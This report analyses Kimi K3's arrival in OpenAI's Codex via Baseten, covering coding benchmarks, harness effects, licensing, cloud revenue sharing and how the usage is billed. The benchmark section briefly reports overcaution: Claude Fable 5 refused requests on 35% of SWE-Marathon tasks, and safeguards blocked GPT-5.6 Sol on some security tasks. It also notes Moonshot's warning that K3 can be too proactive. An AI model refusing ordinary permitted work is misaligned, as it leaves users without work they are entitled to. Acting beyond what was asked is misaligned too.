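DeepSWE is the coding test on the model card that allows the fairest comparison between models. It has 113 programming tasks from 91 open-source projects in five languages. Its makers wrote the tasks from scratch, so models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training. A hand-written program checks whether the finished code behaves correctly. According to Epoch AI, every model on the public leaderboard attempts the full set four times, without internet access and in the same simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. K3 scored 67.3% on that leaderboard, or about 76 tasks in an average run. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0%, about six tasks more.

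Most of the other comparisons use different harnesses for different models:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 67.3 (mini-SWE-agent) | 73.0 (mini-SWE-agent) | 70.0 (mini-SWE-agent) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 (Kimi Code) | 88.8 (Codex) | 88.0 (Terminus 2) |
| FrontierSWE | 81.2 (Kimi Code) | 71.3 (Codex) | 86.6 (from the test's website) |
| SWE-Marathon | 42.0 (Claude Code) | 39.0 (Codex) | 35.0 (Claude Code) |
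| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 | 72.9 (Kimi Code) | 64.8 (Codex) | 76.9 (Claude Code) |

Terminal-Bench tests how well an agent completes tasks through a command line, and the three models scored almost the same on it. The launch post gave Fable 5 a score of 84.6, the same as the older Claude Opus 4.8, so K3 first appeared to lead Fable 5 by almost four points. The later model card corrected Fable 5's score to 88.0.

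K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by ten points on FrontierSWE, but Moonshot ran both models itself, K3 in Moonshot's harness and GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's. The points also measure "dominance", not pass rate. On DeepSWE, which uses the same harness for every model, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than K3.

The last two rows need even more caution. For SWE-Marathon, a set of very long tasks, Moonshot used an early version of the test and adjusted its GPU tasks to run on a different Nvidia chip. On 35% of the tasks, Fable 5 refused a request and Claude Code passed it to Opus 4.8. Kimi Code Bench is Moonshot's own test and includes security work. OpenAI's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol on 10 of the 80 tasks, which probably accounts for much of Sol's low score. A customer whose security work triggers the same safeguards would also be blocked, but the score does not show that K3 writes better code.

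A harness can change a score because it decides which tools the model has, how much of a long command output the model sees and what happens when the conversation history grows too long. With K3, it also matters whether the harness passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it. The size of the effect varies greatly. K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE in Kimi Code, almost the same as in mini-SWE-agent, and did slightly better on Moonshot's own test in Claude Code than in Kimi Code. An earlier model, Kimi K2.7, varied much more in AkitaOnRails' *LLM Benchmark* (2026), scoring 68 in Kimi's command-line program and 86 in OpenCode, another harness, although the two services may not have been running the same version of the model.

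### Independent rankings and a user's test

Vaughan reported that within hours of its launch, K3 ranked first in Arena's front-end code ranking with 1,679 points, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Arena shows people web pages made by two models and asks which they prefer. The result is much better evidence of how K3's pages look than of whether it can find a bug in a large existing program.

Artificial Analysis tested K3 more broadly, with nine evaluations that cover knowledge, reasoning and agent work as well as coding. K3 scored 57 on the combined index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This matches Moonshot's own ranking. The next-highest open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51. K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than Kimi K2.6 did on the same tests.

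In those results, K3's hallucination rate rose to 51%, from 39% for K2.6, but it gave wrong answers to about 27% of all questions, close to K2.6's 26%. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it does not know. K3 had fewer such questions because it answered 46% correctly, against 33% for K2.6.

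Artificial Analysis also rates coding agents as combinations of a model and a harness, and it gave K3 in Kimi Code a score of 61. Its *Grok Build vs. Kimi Code CLI* gives 64 for Grok 4.5 in xAI's own agent, and its *Cursor CLI vs. Kimi Code CLI* gives 46 for GPT-5.5 in Cursor's agent. But GPT-5.5 ran at medium effort, so the 15-point gap does not show how K3 would compare with GPT-5.5 at full effort.

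*I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* (2026) describes an ordinary working session in which a regular Claude Code user kept his setup and changed only the model. K3 felt slow at first, but within an hour he had stopped noticing the difference. He still preferred Opus for difficult decisions because it was better at handling ambiguity and stopping when it should. This fits Moonshot's warning that K3 can be too proactive.

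### Results in Codex, and GPT-6 Astra

None of the scores on K3's model card comes from running it in Codex. Moonshot used Codex only for OpenAI's models and recommends Kimi Code for K3. The *Kimi K3 Agent Harness Benchmark* (2026) tested K3 through OpenRouter in eight harnesses, including Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, with identical tools and 25 complex tasks on business applications. The best and worst pass rates were 20 percentage points apart. Speed and cost also differed widely, and harnesses that made more tool calls did not necessarily do better. The summary gives no separate result for Codex. A 20-point gap is only five tasks out of 25, and if each harness tried each task once, chance could explain much of it.

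By late September OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model than those in Moonshot's tables. LLM Reference lists a DeepSWE 1.1 result for Astra from 22 September, run in mini-SWE-agent at "Extra High" effort, directly below an entry with 74.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.0%, so Astra probably scored between 73.0% and 74.2%, about six or seven points above K3. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, scored 67.0%. On this test, a Codex customer who chose K3 in September got a model roughly as good as GPT-5.5, provided that K3 worked as well in Codex as in mini-SWE-agent.

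## Selling models through other companies' contracts, April to September 2026

When Baseten brought Kimi K3 to Codex at the end of September, large companies had already been buying AI models for months through contracts with companies other than the developer. OpenAI was already supplying models this way, and Amazon's customers had been able to put them on their Amazon bills since April. Kimi K3 had already reached American businesses through Microsoft, GitHub and Amazon.

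### OpenAI's models on Amazon's and Oracle's bills

Until April 2026, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft required developers to use Azure, Microsoft's cloud, for most OpenAI services. A revised agreement, announced on 27 April, let OpenAI sell to companies through whichever cloud they already used. In exchange, OpenAI gave up its share of what Microsoft earned from OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers*. OpenAI announced an expanded deal with Amazon on 28 April.

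The Amazon deal centred on the Bedrock service. OpenAI (2026) announced that Bedrock would offer its models and that developers could connect Codex to them, starting with the command-line program, the desktop app and the extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. The harness stays on the developer's computer, while Amazon runs the model and bills the customer. Eligible customers can count their Codex usage towards their promised spending with AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

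OpenAI aimed the offer at "any company with an AWS commit and Bedrock access". These companies could start using Codex without buying it separately from OpenAI.

The service began as a limited preview. OpenAI included GPT-5.5 in the launch, while Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said that GPT-5.4 was available and GPT-5.5 would follow soon. By September Amazon offered OpenAI's best model, GPT-6 Astra. It became generally available on Bedrock on 8 September, and customers could set up Codex to use it there, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

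Oracle made a similar deal in June. DataCenterNews' *OpenAI & Oracle to offer models on OCI Marketplace* (2026) reported on 11 June that businesses would soon be able to buy OpenAI's models and Codex through Oracle's cloud marketplace. They could pay with eligible Universal Credits, which Oracle's customers buy to use across its cloud services. Oracle handles the purchase and billing. Customers reach the models through an API, which doesn't establish whose servers run them.

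The Oracle deal is the closer precedent for the marketplace OpenAI opened in September, with Baseten among its suppliers. In June, OpenAI was itself a supplier in another company's marketplace.

### Kimi K3 from Baseten, Microsoft and GitHub

American cloud providers were selling Kimi models before K3 existed. AWS added Kimi K2.5 and five other models from Chinese companies to Bedrock on 10 February, according to its *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026) reports that by July Moonshot had its own listing on AWS Marketplace, where companies buy software through their Amazon accounts.

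K3 spread faster. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven providers offering it through OpenRouter on 27 July, the day Moonshot released the weights. Baseten also sold it directly, which is the simplest arrangement for customers to understand. They sign up with Baseten, send requests with a Baseten key and pay Baseten, which runs the model. Baseten's sample request used Chat Completions, the format that Codex had stopped accepting in February, so copying the sample was not enough to use K3 in Codex.

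Three days later K3 was on Microsoft Foundry, where Azure customers buy models. Fireworks AI, an American inference provider that competes with Baseten, runs the model. Microsoft handles purchasing, user accounts, billing and governance, as TechNode reported. Customers buy K3 through their Azure accounts, but Microsoft's catalogue entry, *FW-Kimi-K3*, labels the service a "Non-Microsoft Product". Different compliance rules apply to it, and customer data leaves Microsoft's systems.

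Fireworks had prepared for K3 much as Baseten had. It wrote its own GPU code for the model's unusual attention layers and experts, according to Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*.

OpenAI adopted nearly the same arrangement as Foundry's two months later, with OpenAI in Microsoft's role and Baseten in Fireworks's. Foundry also offered K3 through the Responses API, so an Azure customer could in principle have connected Codex to K3 at the end of July and paid Microsoft for it.

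GitHub, which Microsoft owns, added K3 on 6 August to Copilot, a coding assistant that competes with Codex. Developers could select K3 in Copilot's command-line program, its cloud agent and most of the editors it supports. GitHub describes K3 as "hosted by GitHub on Fireworks AI", which probably means GitHub manages the deployment and Fireworks supplies the machines and the software that runs the model. The customer has a contract only with GitHub, which charges for usage at the provider's list price.

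GitHub kept K3 off by default for business and enterprise customers, and an administrator had to enable it. GitHub advised administrators to first check open-weight models against their own security, compliance and data rules.

### What Kimi K3's licence requires of hosts

The Kimi K3 License, which Moonshot published with the weights on Hugging Face, determines whether a company may sell access to K3. It lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the model, but sets conditions for large businesses.

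The licence's most important condition concerns "Model as a Service", which it defines as giving a third party access to a language model and meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. Baseten's API is a clear example. If a company or one of its affiliates runs such a business, and the group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any twelve consecutive months, the company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

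The $20 million threshold applies to the combined revenue of the company and its affiliates, from any source. A cloud group with billions in revenue therefore needs an agreement before it sells K3 at all. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*, an analysis from the day of the release, calls the threshold "comically low" and concludes that nearly every inference provider will have to deal with Moonshot.

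Earlier Kimi licences had no such condition. Willison noted that Kimi K2's July 2025 licence was the standard MIT licence plus a requirement that very large products display the model's name. Under K3's licence, which keeps that rule, a product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue must show "Kimi K3" prominently on its user interface.

Several kinds of use are exempt from these requirements. A company that runs K3 only for its own staff needs no agreement, whatever its size. The definition of Model as a Service excludes companies that only relay requests to a model someone else hosts, and end-user products that offer the model only within particular features or harnesses. Customers that get K3 from Moonshot itself or from one of its "certified inference partners" are exempt from both the agreement and the display rule.

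GitHub probably relies on the exemption for certified partners. Copilot looks like an end-user product, but the licence counts affiliates, and GitHub's parent, Microsoft, runs a large Model as a Service business. If Moonshot has certified Fireworks, Microsoft's business does not matter.

For K3 in Codex, the same reading suggests that Baseten needs an agreement with Moonshot and OpenAI does not. Baseten runs the model and sells access to it, and its revenue is almost certainly above $20 million. OpenAI also has a Model as a Service business, but the licence binds those who obtain a copy of K3, and OpenAI doesn't need a copy while Baseten hosts the model.

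The licence sets no price. A host that passes the $20 million threshold only has to negotiate. *免费的代价*, an analysis published on 10 September by the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost), corrects the common misreading that Moonshot then automatically takes 30%.

Unlike Moonshot, the Chinese developer Zhipu released its model GLM-5.3-Flash under the plain MIT licence in August, so cloud providers can sell it without asking or paying. An article in 钛媒体 attributes the difference to the companies' sources of revenue. It says Zhipu earned 86.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from its own platform and API, and free weights bring developers to that platform, while Moonshot depends on outside hosts. But the same article puts the API's share of Moonshot's revenue at over 70%, which weakens this explanation.

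Interconnected's explanation is more convincing. Moonshot had too few machines to serve everyone who wanted K3, and it paused new sign-ups after the launch. It needed other companies to meet the demand and wanted a share of what they earned. It was also preparing to sell shares in Hong Kong, and income from hosts would show investors that a company can give its weights away and still make money from them.

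Requiring a contract also creates a legal risk. Under the older licences, an American host could download a Kimi model and sell access without dealing with Moonshot, and it was unclear whether the US government could forbid that. Interconnected points out that a signed agreement is plainly a business transaction with a Chinese company, which the government has clearer powers to block.

### Moonshot's revenue share and Amazon Bedrock

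The most detailed account of what Moonshot asks for is a Reuters report of 26 August, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3*. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's clouds. They described the talks as early and the outcome as uncertain. The three cloud companies declined to comment, and Moonshot did not respond. By then, K3 had been on Foundry for almost four weeks with Fireworks hosting it, so Microsoft was presumably negotiating to host a model it already sold.

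One of the sources listed the revenue split, access to data and the auditing of token usage as unresolved. 钛媒体 explains why these are harder to settle with Amazon than with a company that sells mainly by the token. Large customers sign annual contracts with discounts, reserved capacity and many products in one package. Suppose a bank's K3 usage would cost $500,000 at list price, and the bank gets a 20% discount on everything it buys from its cloud provider. A 30% share would be $150,000 if based on the list price and $120,000 if based on what the bank paid. Moonshot and the cloud provider have to agree on which price to use, and the same question comes up with every large customer.

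Moonshot also needs some way to check the token count. AWS says it runs third-party models on Bedrock entirely on infrastructure it operates and does not share customers' content with the models' developers. Amazon could still report the number of tokens without revealing prompts, but Moonshot would have to trust that number or obtain the right to audit it.

K3 was available on Bedrock by 21 September. Amazon runs the model there, bills for it and has the contract with the customer. *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (吕, 2026), published by the business news outlet Yicai, reported that the rumoured revenue sharing between Moonshot and foreign clouds had taken effect. The clouds list Kimi models and share revenue with Moonshot according to usage. Alibaba's cloud had made a similar deal.

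Yicai's report is the best available source for a revenue share with Amazon, but it attributes the terms only to what Yicai had learned, gives no percentage and quotes neither company. Its headline presents revenue sharing as settled, while the text describes the deals with several foreign clouds as still in progress. 钛媒体's *亚马逊官宣接入Kimi K3，Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* came out eleven minutes earlier with much of the same wording, so the two reports probably share a source and should count as one. 钛媒体 also said this was the first time a Chinese developer had supplied the world's three biggest clouds for a share of revenue, although the only new listing it reported among the three was Amazon's.

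Amazon is far above the licence's $20 million threshold and hosts K3 itself, so it could not lawfully offer the model on Bedrock without an agreement with Moonshot. Such an agreement therefore very likely exists, and it quite likely includes a revenue share. The 30% was Moonshot's opening demand, and nobody has reported what Amazon accepted. 钛媒体 wrote that the industry had generally regarded 20% as the upper limit for such deals.

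By 21 September, a company could already buy both GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 on Bedrock through its Amazon account. Eight days later, OpenAI's own contracts covered the same two models.

### Whether Moonshot earns anything from Codex

No payment to Moonshot for the use of Kimi K3 in Codex is publicly known. 凤凰网's *中国大模型首次！Kimi K3进入OpenAI企业付费结算体系* (2026) reports no payment from OpenAI or Baseten to Moonshot. The Bedrock revenue share it mentions soon after the Codex news is a separate deal.

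If Moonshot does earn something, the money most likely comes from Baseten. Reuters's sources said Moonshot had signed revenue-sharing agreements with some smaller clouds, but did not name them. Umans AI, a competitor of Baseten, named Fireworks and Baseten as typical members of programmes in which developers brief selected providers before a release and take a share of their revenue. Umans said that it was not in Moonshot's programme and that no revenue changed hands between the two companies. It was describing the industry in general and, as an outsider, would not have seen Baseten's contract. But Moonshot did give Baseten the weights early, which is consistent with membership of such a programme. Together AI, another American host, has announced a strategic partnership with Moonshot, so agreements of some kind between Moonshot and US providers are not unusual.

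A share based on usage would probably include requests from Codex, because Baseten runs the same model on its own servers whether the customer pays Baseten or OpenAI. A fixed fee would not change with Codex usage.

| Route, with 2026 date | Who runs the model | Who bills | Customer's contract | Payment to Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Bedrock, 28 April | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Not applicable |
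| OpenAI models through Oracle, announced 11 June | Not stated | Oracle | Oracle | Not applicable |
| Kimi K3 on Baseten's API, 27 July | Baseten | Baseten | Baseten | Revenue share likely, not confirmed |
| Kimi K3 on Foundry, 30 July | Fireworks | Microsoft | Microsoft, with separate data terms | Not disclosed |
| Kimi K3 in Copilot, 6 August | GitHub, on Fireworks | GitHub | GitHub | Not disclosed |
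| Kimi K3 on Bedrock, by 21 September | Amazon | Amazon | Amazon | Revenue share reported, percentage unknown |
| Kimi K3 in Codex, 29 September | Baseten | Charged to the OpenAI commitment | OpenAI | None known |

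## The September announcement and how the billing works

OpenAI made more than 20 announcements at DevDay, its annual developer conference, on 29 September 2026. CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026) led with a cheaper model and tools that run continuously. The OpenAI Marketplace launched the same day but received much less attention. No heading in OpenAI's conference recap mentions it, and most public information about it comes from the companies that sell through it.

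Two of those companies quickly announced that they had joined. DevRev, the support software company, put out a press release on 29 September. The video company Runway also announced that it was a launch partner, and gen-ai.news summarised its announcement in *Runway Joins the OpenAI Marketplace* (2026) at about 10:30 that morning, San Francisco time.

The first reports of Kimi K3 in Codex came seven hours later. At 08:42 on 30 September in Beijing (17:42 on 29 September in San Francisco), 新浪财经 published a short item on Philip Kiely's post. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI Codex支持原生调用GLM-5.3 Flash与Kimi K3等模型* carried the same text and timestamp. In this Chinese version, Kiely wrote that company teams could now use open models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 "natively" in Codex and count the cost towards their OpenAI commitment. Tibo Sottiaux of OpenAI reposted Kiely's post, adding that he was proud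 of it and that openness was the way forward.

Sottiaux's comment is the closest thing to a confirmation from OpenAI in the coverage. It shows that a senior person on the Codex team knew about and approved of the arrangement, but Sottiaux did not give its terms.

### Baseten's announcement and the reports that followed

Chinese outlets reported Baseten's own announcement on the evening of 30 September, Beijing time. IT之家 wrote at 18:31 that Baseten had announced the partnership "today". Baseten probably announced it during the working day of 29 September in San Francisco, where 9 a.m. was midnight in Beijing, the start of 30 September.

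IT之家, which gave the fullest account, reported that OpenAI's business customers could reach Kimi K3 through Codex or through the Responses API, so a company could also use the model in its own software. It described the benefit as more AI for the same budget. Baseten promised to run all the models it offers on servers in the United States and to apply zero data retention to every prompt.

Most other articles contain less information. 财闻's *Kimi K3接入OpenAI Codex企业通道，中国大模型首次进入OpenAI企业付费结算体系* (2026), published twelve minutes before IT之家's article, is two sentences long. One reports that the cost of using Kimi K3 counts directly towards a company's existing OpenAI commitment, and that the company doesn't need to approve a new supplier. The other calls this the first time a Chinese open model has entered OpenAI's enterprise purchasing system.

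The next morning, 凤凰网 repeated those two sentences almost unchanged, crediting unnamed media. 环球网's *中国开源模型首次进入OpenAI企业客户采购体系* (2026) also repeated them, crediting the financial newswire 财联社. TechNode had published a short English summary of Sina Finance's coverage late on 30 September. Seven articles on the subject therefore rest on three pieces of evidence: Kiely's post, Sottiaux's repost and Baseten's announcement, and none of the articles quotes Moonshot on the deal.

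The reports also differ on the Zhipu model's name. IT之家 called it GLM 5.3, while Kiely called it GLM-5.3 Flash in both versions of his post. Kiely works for Baseten, which sells the model, so Flash is probably right and IT之家 probably shortened the name.

The best evidence suggests that at least some customers could use Kimi K3 on 29 September, but the sources differ on availability. Kiely wrote that teams could use the models "now". TechNode wrote that Kimi K3 "is entering" the channel, though that may just be headline style. DevRev wrote that the Marketplace "will give" eligible customers a way to spend their commitments on DevRev's products. Kiely and DevRev could both be right if OpenAI opened the Marketplace when only some partners were ready to sell.

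"Natively" probably means that Codex can use the models without a translating proxy. The term could apply whether Kimi K3 appears in Codex's model menu or someone at the customer first has to enter Baseten's address in the settings file.

### What the OpenAI Marketplace sells, and to whom

OpenAI described its plan for the Marketplace in a job advertisement, *Head of Marketplace*, that seems to predate the launch. Business customers would be able to find, assess and buy other companies' products there. The person hired would work on procurement, billing, identity and security, and set standards for the quality and safety of what partners sell.

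The advertisement describes those products as "built on and with OpenAI's models", which does not fit Kimi K3, because Moonshot built it and a customer who calls it through the Responses API may not use an OpenAI model at all. Either the advertisement was loosely worded or OpenAI broadened the plan before the launch.

The Marketplace is also different from the "app store" in CNA's headline. That term refers to OpenAI's announcement at DevDay that companies such as Adobe could offer their software directly inside ChatGPT, where any user might come across it. The Marketplace changes how a company pays for software, and a developer who uses Kimi K3 in Codex may never see it.

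The known launch partners sell different things. DevRev sells support software. Runway offers its own video model, Gen-4.5, alongside Seedance 2.5 from the Chinese company ByteDance, GPT Image 2.5 from OpenAI and V4 from the voice company ElevenLabs, so a customer could spend an OpenAI commitment at Runway to use an OpenAI model. Baseten sells access to models by the token, so its charges change with every request and are much harder to put on an invoice than an annual software subscription.

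According to DevRev, the Marketplace is open to "eligible" OpenAI enterprise customers, but no public definition of eligibility is known. A customer presumably needs a spending commitment with OpenAI, which would rule out individual subscribers and companies that pay for what they use each month.

Some large users of Codex may also have no such commitment, because they buy it from a cloud company. Since 9 November, for example, Amazon's customers have been able to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, which includes Codex, and apply "eligible spend" to their commitments with Amazon, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*. A company that buys Codex only through Amazon owes its minimum spend to Amazon. It would probably need a contract with OpenAI to use the Baseten arrangement, but it can buy Kimi K3 on Bedrock without one.

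### Caps, fees and regional limits

OpenAI has not published its terms for Marketplace purchases. It is unclear whether all or only part of the money spent with Baseten counts towards a commitment, whether OpenAI keeps a percentage of each sale, and whether it limits the offer to certain countries.

Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’*, describes three marketplaces where cloud companies sell OpenAI's products, which show what limits are common. Google's customers can buy OpenAI's models with money they have already committed to Google, and everything appears on one invoice. Oracle restricts its offer to customers in the United States and to "eligible" credits, and Amazon also counts only eligible spending. OpenAI sells through all three, so its own marketplace probably has similar conditions.

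OpenAI might also cap the share of a customer's commitment that Kimi K3 usage can meet. Some cloud contracts cap marketplace purchases this way because the cloud company mainly wants to sell its own services, and OpenAI has the same reason to do so.

Marketplace operators also usually keep part of each sale. In the job advertisement, OpenAI made the new head responsible for "partner economics", which would include how it divides the money with its partners, and for "private offers", which are prices a seller agrees with one customer. A large customer might therefore pay a different price for Kimi K3 than the one on Baseten's website.

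A company should ask OpenAI about all of this before it moves any work to Kimi K3. It should also ask whether unused commitment expires, because most of the financial benefit depends on that.

### One request, from the developer to the invoice

The table follows a request from a developer at a company with an OpenAI commitment, who asks Codex to fix the failing test from the earlier example using Kimi K3, through to the invoice. "Documented" means that one of the companies or a press report has described the step. "Inferred" means that the step has to happen in some form, but nobody has publicly described it for this arrangement.

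| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer | Chooses Kimi K3 in Codex and describes the task | Documented, except for how the developer chooses the model |
| 2. Codex | Builds the prompt and sends it in the Responses format | Documented |
| 3. Connection | The prompt reaches Baseten's servers in the United States | Documented, except for the route |
| 4. Baseten | Runs Kimi K3 and returns a tool call or a final message | Documented |
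| 5. Codex | Runs the command, adds the result and sends a longer prompt, until a final message arrives | Documented |
| 6. Usage record | Baseten or OpenAI counts the tokens and assigns them to the customer | Inferred |
| 7. Commitment | OpenAI counts the charge towards the customer's minimum spend | Documented, except for when this happens |
| 8. Invoice | OpenAI bills the customer and pays Baseten | Inferred |

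The largest gap is in step 3. Codex might send the prompt straight to Baseten, with a key that Baseten has linked to the customer's Marketplace purchase. Software companies often sell through cloud marketplaces this way. The customer signs up in the marketplace and uses the seller's own servers, and the seller reports the usage back to the marketplace. Or Codex might send the prompt to OpenAI as usual, and OpenAI might pass it on to Baseten, in which case the developer would need no new key or server address.

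IT之家 says customers can use either Codex or the Responses API, which fits both routes because Baseten could accept requests in the Responses format on its own servers. The word "natively" may point slightly towards the route through OpenAI, but it is weak evidence because it is a single translated word.

If prompts pass through OpenAI, two companies handle the customer's source code, and Baseten's promise of zero data retention does not cover OpenAI. If prompts go directly to Baseten, OpenAI does not need to see the code, but it has to rely on Baseten's token count.

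In step 4, Baseten probably uses the same shared service it sells to everyone else by the token. outages.live's *Elevated errors for Kimi-K3 on Model APIs* (2026) records that on 5 November Baseten reported an unusual number of errors for Kimi K3 on that service. Customers with reserved machines were not affected. Baseten did not mention Codex, but if Codex requests go to the shared service, developers using Kimi K3 in Codex would have had errors too. Public information does not show whether they should contact OpenAI, which bills them, or Baseten, which runs the model.

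The usage record in step 6 needs only a few numbers. For the failing-test example, it would show 18,000 tokens of new input, up to 52,000 of cached input and the number of tokens Kimi K3 wrote. Neither company has to store the prompts to record these numbers, so billing by the token is compatible with zero data retention.

Someone also has to match those numbers to the right contract. 字母榜's *OpenAI把Codex“拆开卖了”* lists authentication among the jobs of the Codex harness, so Codex must send some credential with each request, and that credential probably determines who gets the bill. A developer who connects Codex to Baseten with an ordinary Baseten key, for instance through Baseten Switch, would use the same model in the same program, but the charge would most likely go to a Baseten account and not count toward the OpenAI commitment. A company that wants to use up its commitment would need to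 check which credential its developers have.

Steps 7 and 8 may take place weeks after the developer's request. Kiely, Baseten and the press all say the spending counts towards the commitment, so that part is well supported. The claim that customers receive a single invoice is an inference from TechNode's report that they need no separate supplier contract, and from how Google bills for OpenAI's models. If the customer has paid its commitment in advance, the invoice may show only a lower balance rather than an amount due.

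### A $1,000,000 commitment and $50,000 of Kimi K3

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A firm has promised to spend $1,000,000 with OpenAI over twelve months. It has used $700,000 so far and expects to use $50,000 of Kimi K3 before the year ends. To keep the comparison simple, assume that:

- the firm loses any commitment it has not used by the end of the year;
- usage above the commitment costs the same as usage within it;
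- Kimi K3 has the same price whether OpenAI or Baseten sends the bill, and all of it counts towards the commitment.

If OpenAI bills the Kimi K3 usage, the firm will have used $750,000 and have $250,000 left to spend. If the firm signs a separate contract with Baseten instead, it will have $300,000 left to spend with OpenAI and a separate $50,000 bill from Baseten.

The firm owes OpenAI the full $1,000,000 whether it pays the $50,000 for Kimi K3 out of that commitment or out of its bank account. The real cost of Kimi K3 is therefore the amount it adds to the firm's total spending for the year, which depends on how much of the commitment the firm would otherwise have left unused.

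The extra cost of Kimi K3 depends on how fast the firm is spending. If it took nine months to use $700,000 and continues at the same rate, it will use about $933,000 by the end of the year and waste $67,000. The $50,000 of Kimi K3 fits within that $67,000, so it costs nothing extra. If the firm took only eight months, it is on course to use $1,050,000, so it will waste nothing and Kimi K3 will cost the full $50,000.

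| OpenAI usage by year end, without Kimi K3 | Unused commitment | Total paid if OpenAI bills Kimi K3 | Total paid with a separate contract | Real cost of Kimi K3 through OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $933,000 | $67,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 | $0 |
| $980,000 | $20,000 | $1,030,000 | $1,050,000 | $30,000 |
| $1,050,000 | $0 | $1,100,000 | $1,100,000 | $50,000 |

The rule behind the table is short. If K is the cost of the Kimi K3 usage and U is the commitment that would otherwise go unused:

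```
real cost through OpenAI          = K − min(K, U)
real cost with separate contract  = K
saving from billing via OpenAI    = min(K, U)
```

A firm can save at most the unused part of its commitment. If it expects to use the full commitment, the only benefit is not having to add a supplier.

Kimi K3 might instead replace some of the firm's other usage. Suppose the firm was on course to spend $1,050,000 with OpenAI, and the $50,000 of Kimi K3 does work that would have cost $80,000 with OpenAI's models. Its usage of OpenAI's models falls to $970,000. If OpenAI bills for Kimi K3, the total is $1,020,000 and the firm saves $30,000. With a separate contract, the firm still owes OpenAI $1,000,000 and pays Baseten $50,000, so it spends $1,050,000 and saves nothing.

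The firm on course for $933,000 would not save money this year by switching models. It pays OpenAI $1,000,000 either way, and a separate contract would add $50,000. It has reason to choose Kimi K3 only if it wants more work done or if the model does a particular job better.

The result depends on the assumed contract terms. If OpenAI lets customers carry unused commitment into the next year, the $67,000 is not lost, and using it on Kimi K3 is no longer free. If OpenAI let partner products fill only 3% of a commitment, only $30,000 of the Kimi K3 usage would count, and the other $20,000 would be an extra cost even for the firm with $67,000 of unused commitment.

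The price might also differ. If the same usage cost $55,000 through OpenAI and $50,000 from Baseten, the firm with no unused commitment would pay $5,000 more by going through OpenAI. The firm on course to spend $933,000 would still pay nothing extra.

### Was Kimi K3 the first Chinese open model in OpenAI's billing?

The claim that a Chinese open model had entered OpenAI's enterprise billing for the first time seems to come from the Chinese press. 财闻 presented it as its own reading of the news, introducing it with "this means", and IT之家 used a similar phrase. TechNode attributed it to Sina Finance. None of them attributed it to Baseten, OpenAI or Moonshot.

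The claim also changed as it spread. IT之家 applied it to Chinese open models as a group and named Zhipu's GLM alongside Kimi K3. 财闻, 环球网 and 凤凰网 left GLM out, so their readers would naturally conclude that Kimi K3 alone was the first. 凤凰网's headline announced a first for any Chinese large model, although its text mentioned only open models.

Kimi K3 was at most joint first with GLM-5.3 Flash. Kiely named both models in the same sentence of his post, and in the Chinese versions he named GLM-5.3 Flash before Kimi K3.

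Runway's listing of Seedance 2.5 makes the headline about Chinese large models harder to defend. Seedance 2.5 is a large model from ByteDance, a Chinese company, and gen-ai.news reported it as part of Runway's Marketplace offer seven hours before the first reports of Kiely's post. The listing probably does not affect the claim about open models, because ByteDance has generally sold Seedance as a service without releasing the weights.

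Some customers may not have been able to use Seedance, though. When an earlier version came to Runway, customers in the United States could not use it at first, according to No Film School's *Seedance 2.0 is Now on Runway*. If version 2.5 was similarly restricted in September, many of OpenAI's American customers could have bought Runway through the Marketplace without getting the Chinese model. gen-ai.news also wrote about simpler purchasing in general and did not mention spending commitments.

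GLM-5.3 Flash and Kimi K3 were probably the first Chinese open-weight models that customers could charge to an OpenAI commitment. No earlier case is known. But according to IT之家, Baseten was one of the first providers of open models in the Marketplace, not the only one, so another provider could have listed a Chinese model on the same day.

Being first also meant less than the headlines suggested. The Marketplace opened on 29 September, so any Chinese model available that day would have been among the first. Hardly any of OpenAI's enterprise customers can have bought anything through it on its first day, although 财闻 called it their "mainstream" payment channel. By then, large American companies had been able to buy Kimi K3 through Microsoft for two months.

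## What Kimi K3 costs in Codex and who gains

Kimi K3 was no longer the cheap option by the time customers could charge it to an OpenAI commitment. On 29 September 2026, the day of Kiely's post, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-range model that cost a third less than K3 for both new input and output. K3 was still much cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best model at the time, so whether K3 saves money depends on which OpenAI model it replaces.

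### List prices in late September 2026

| Price per million tokens | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |

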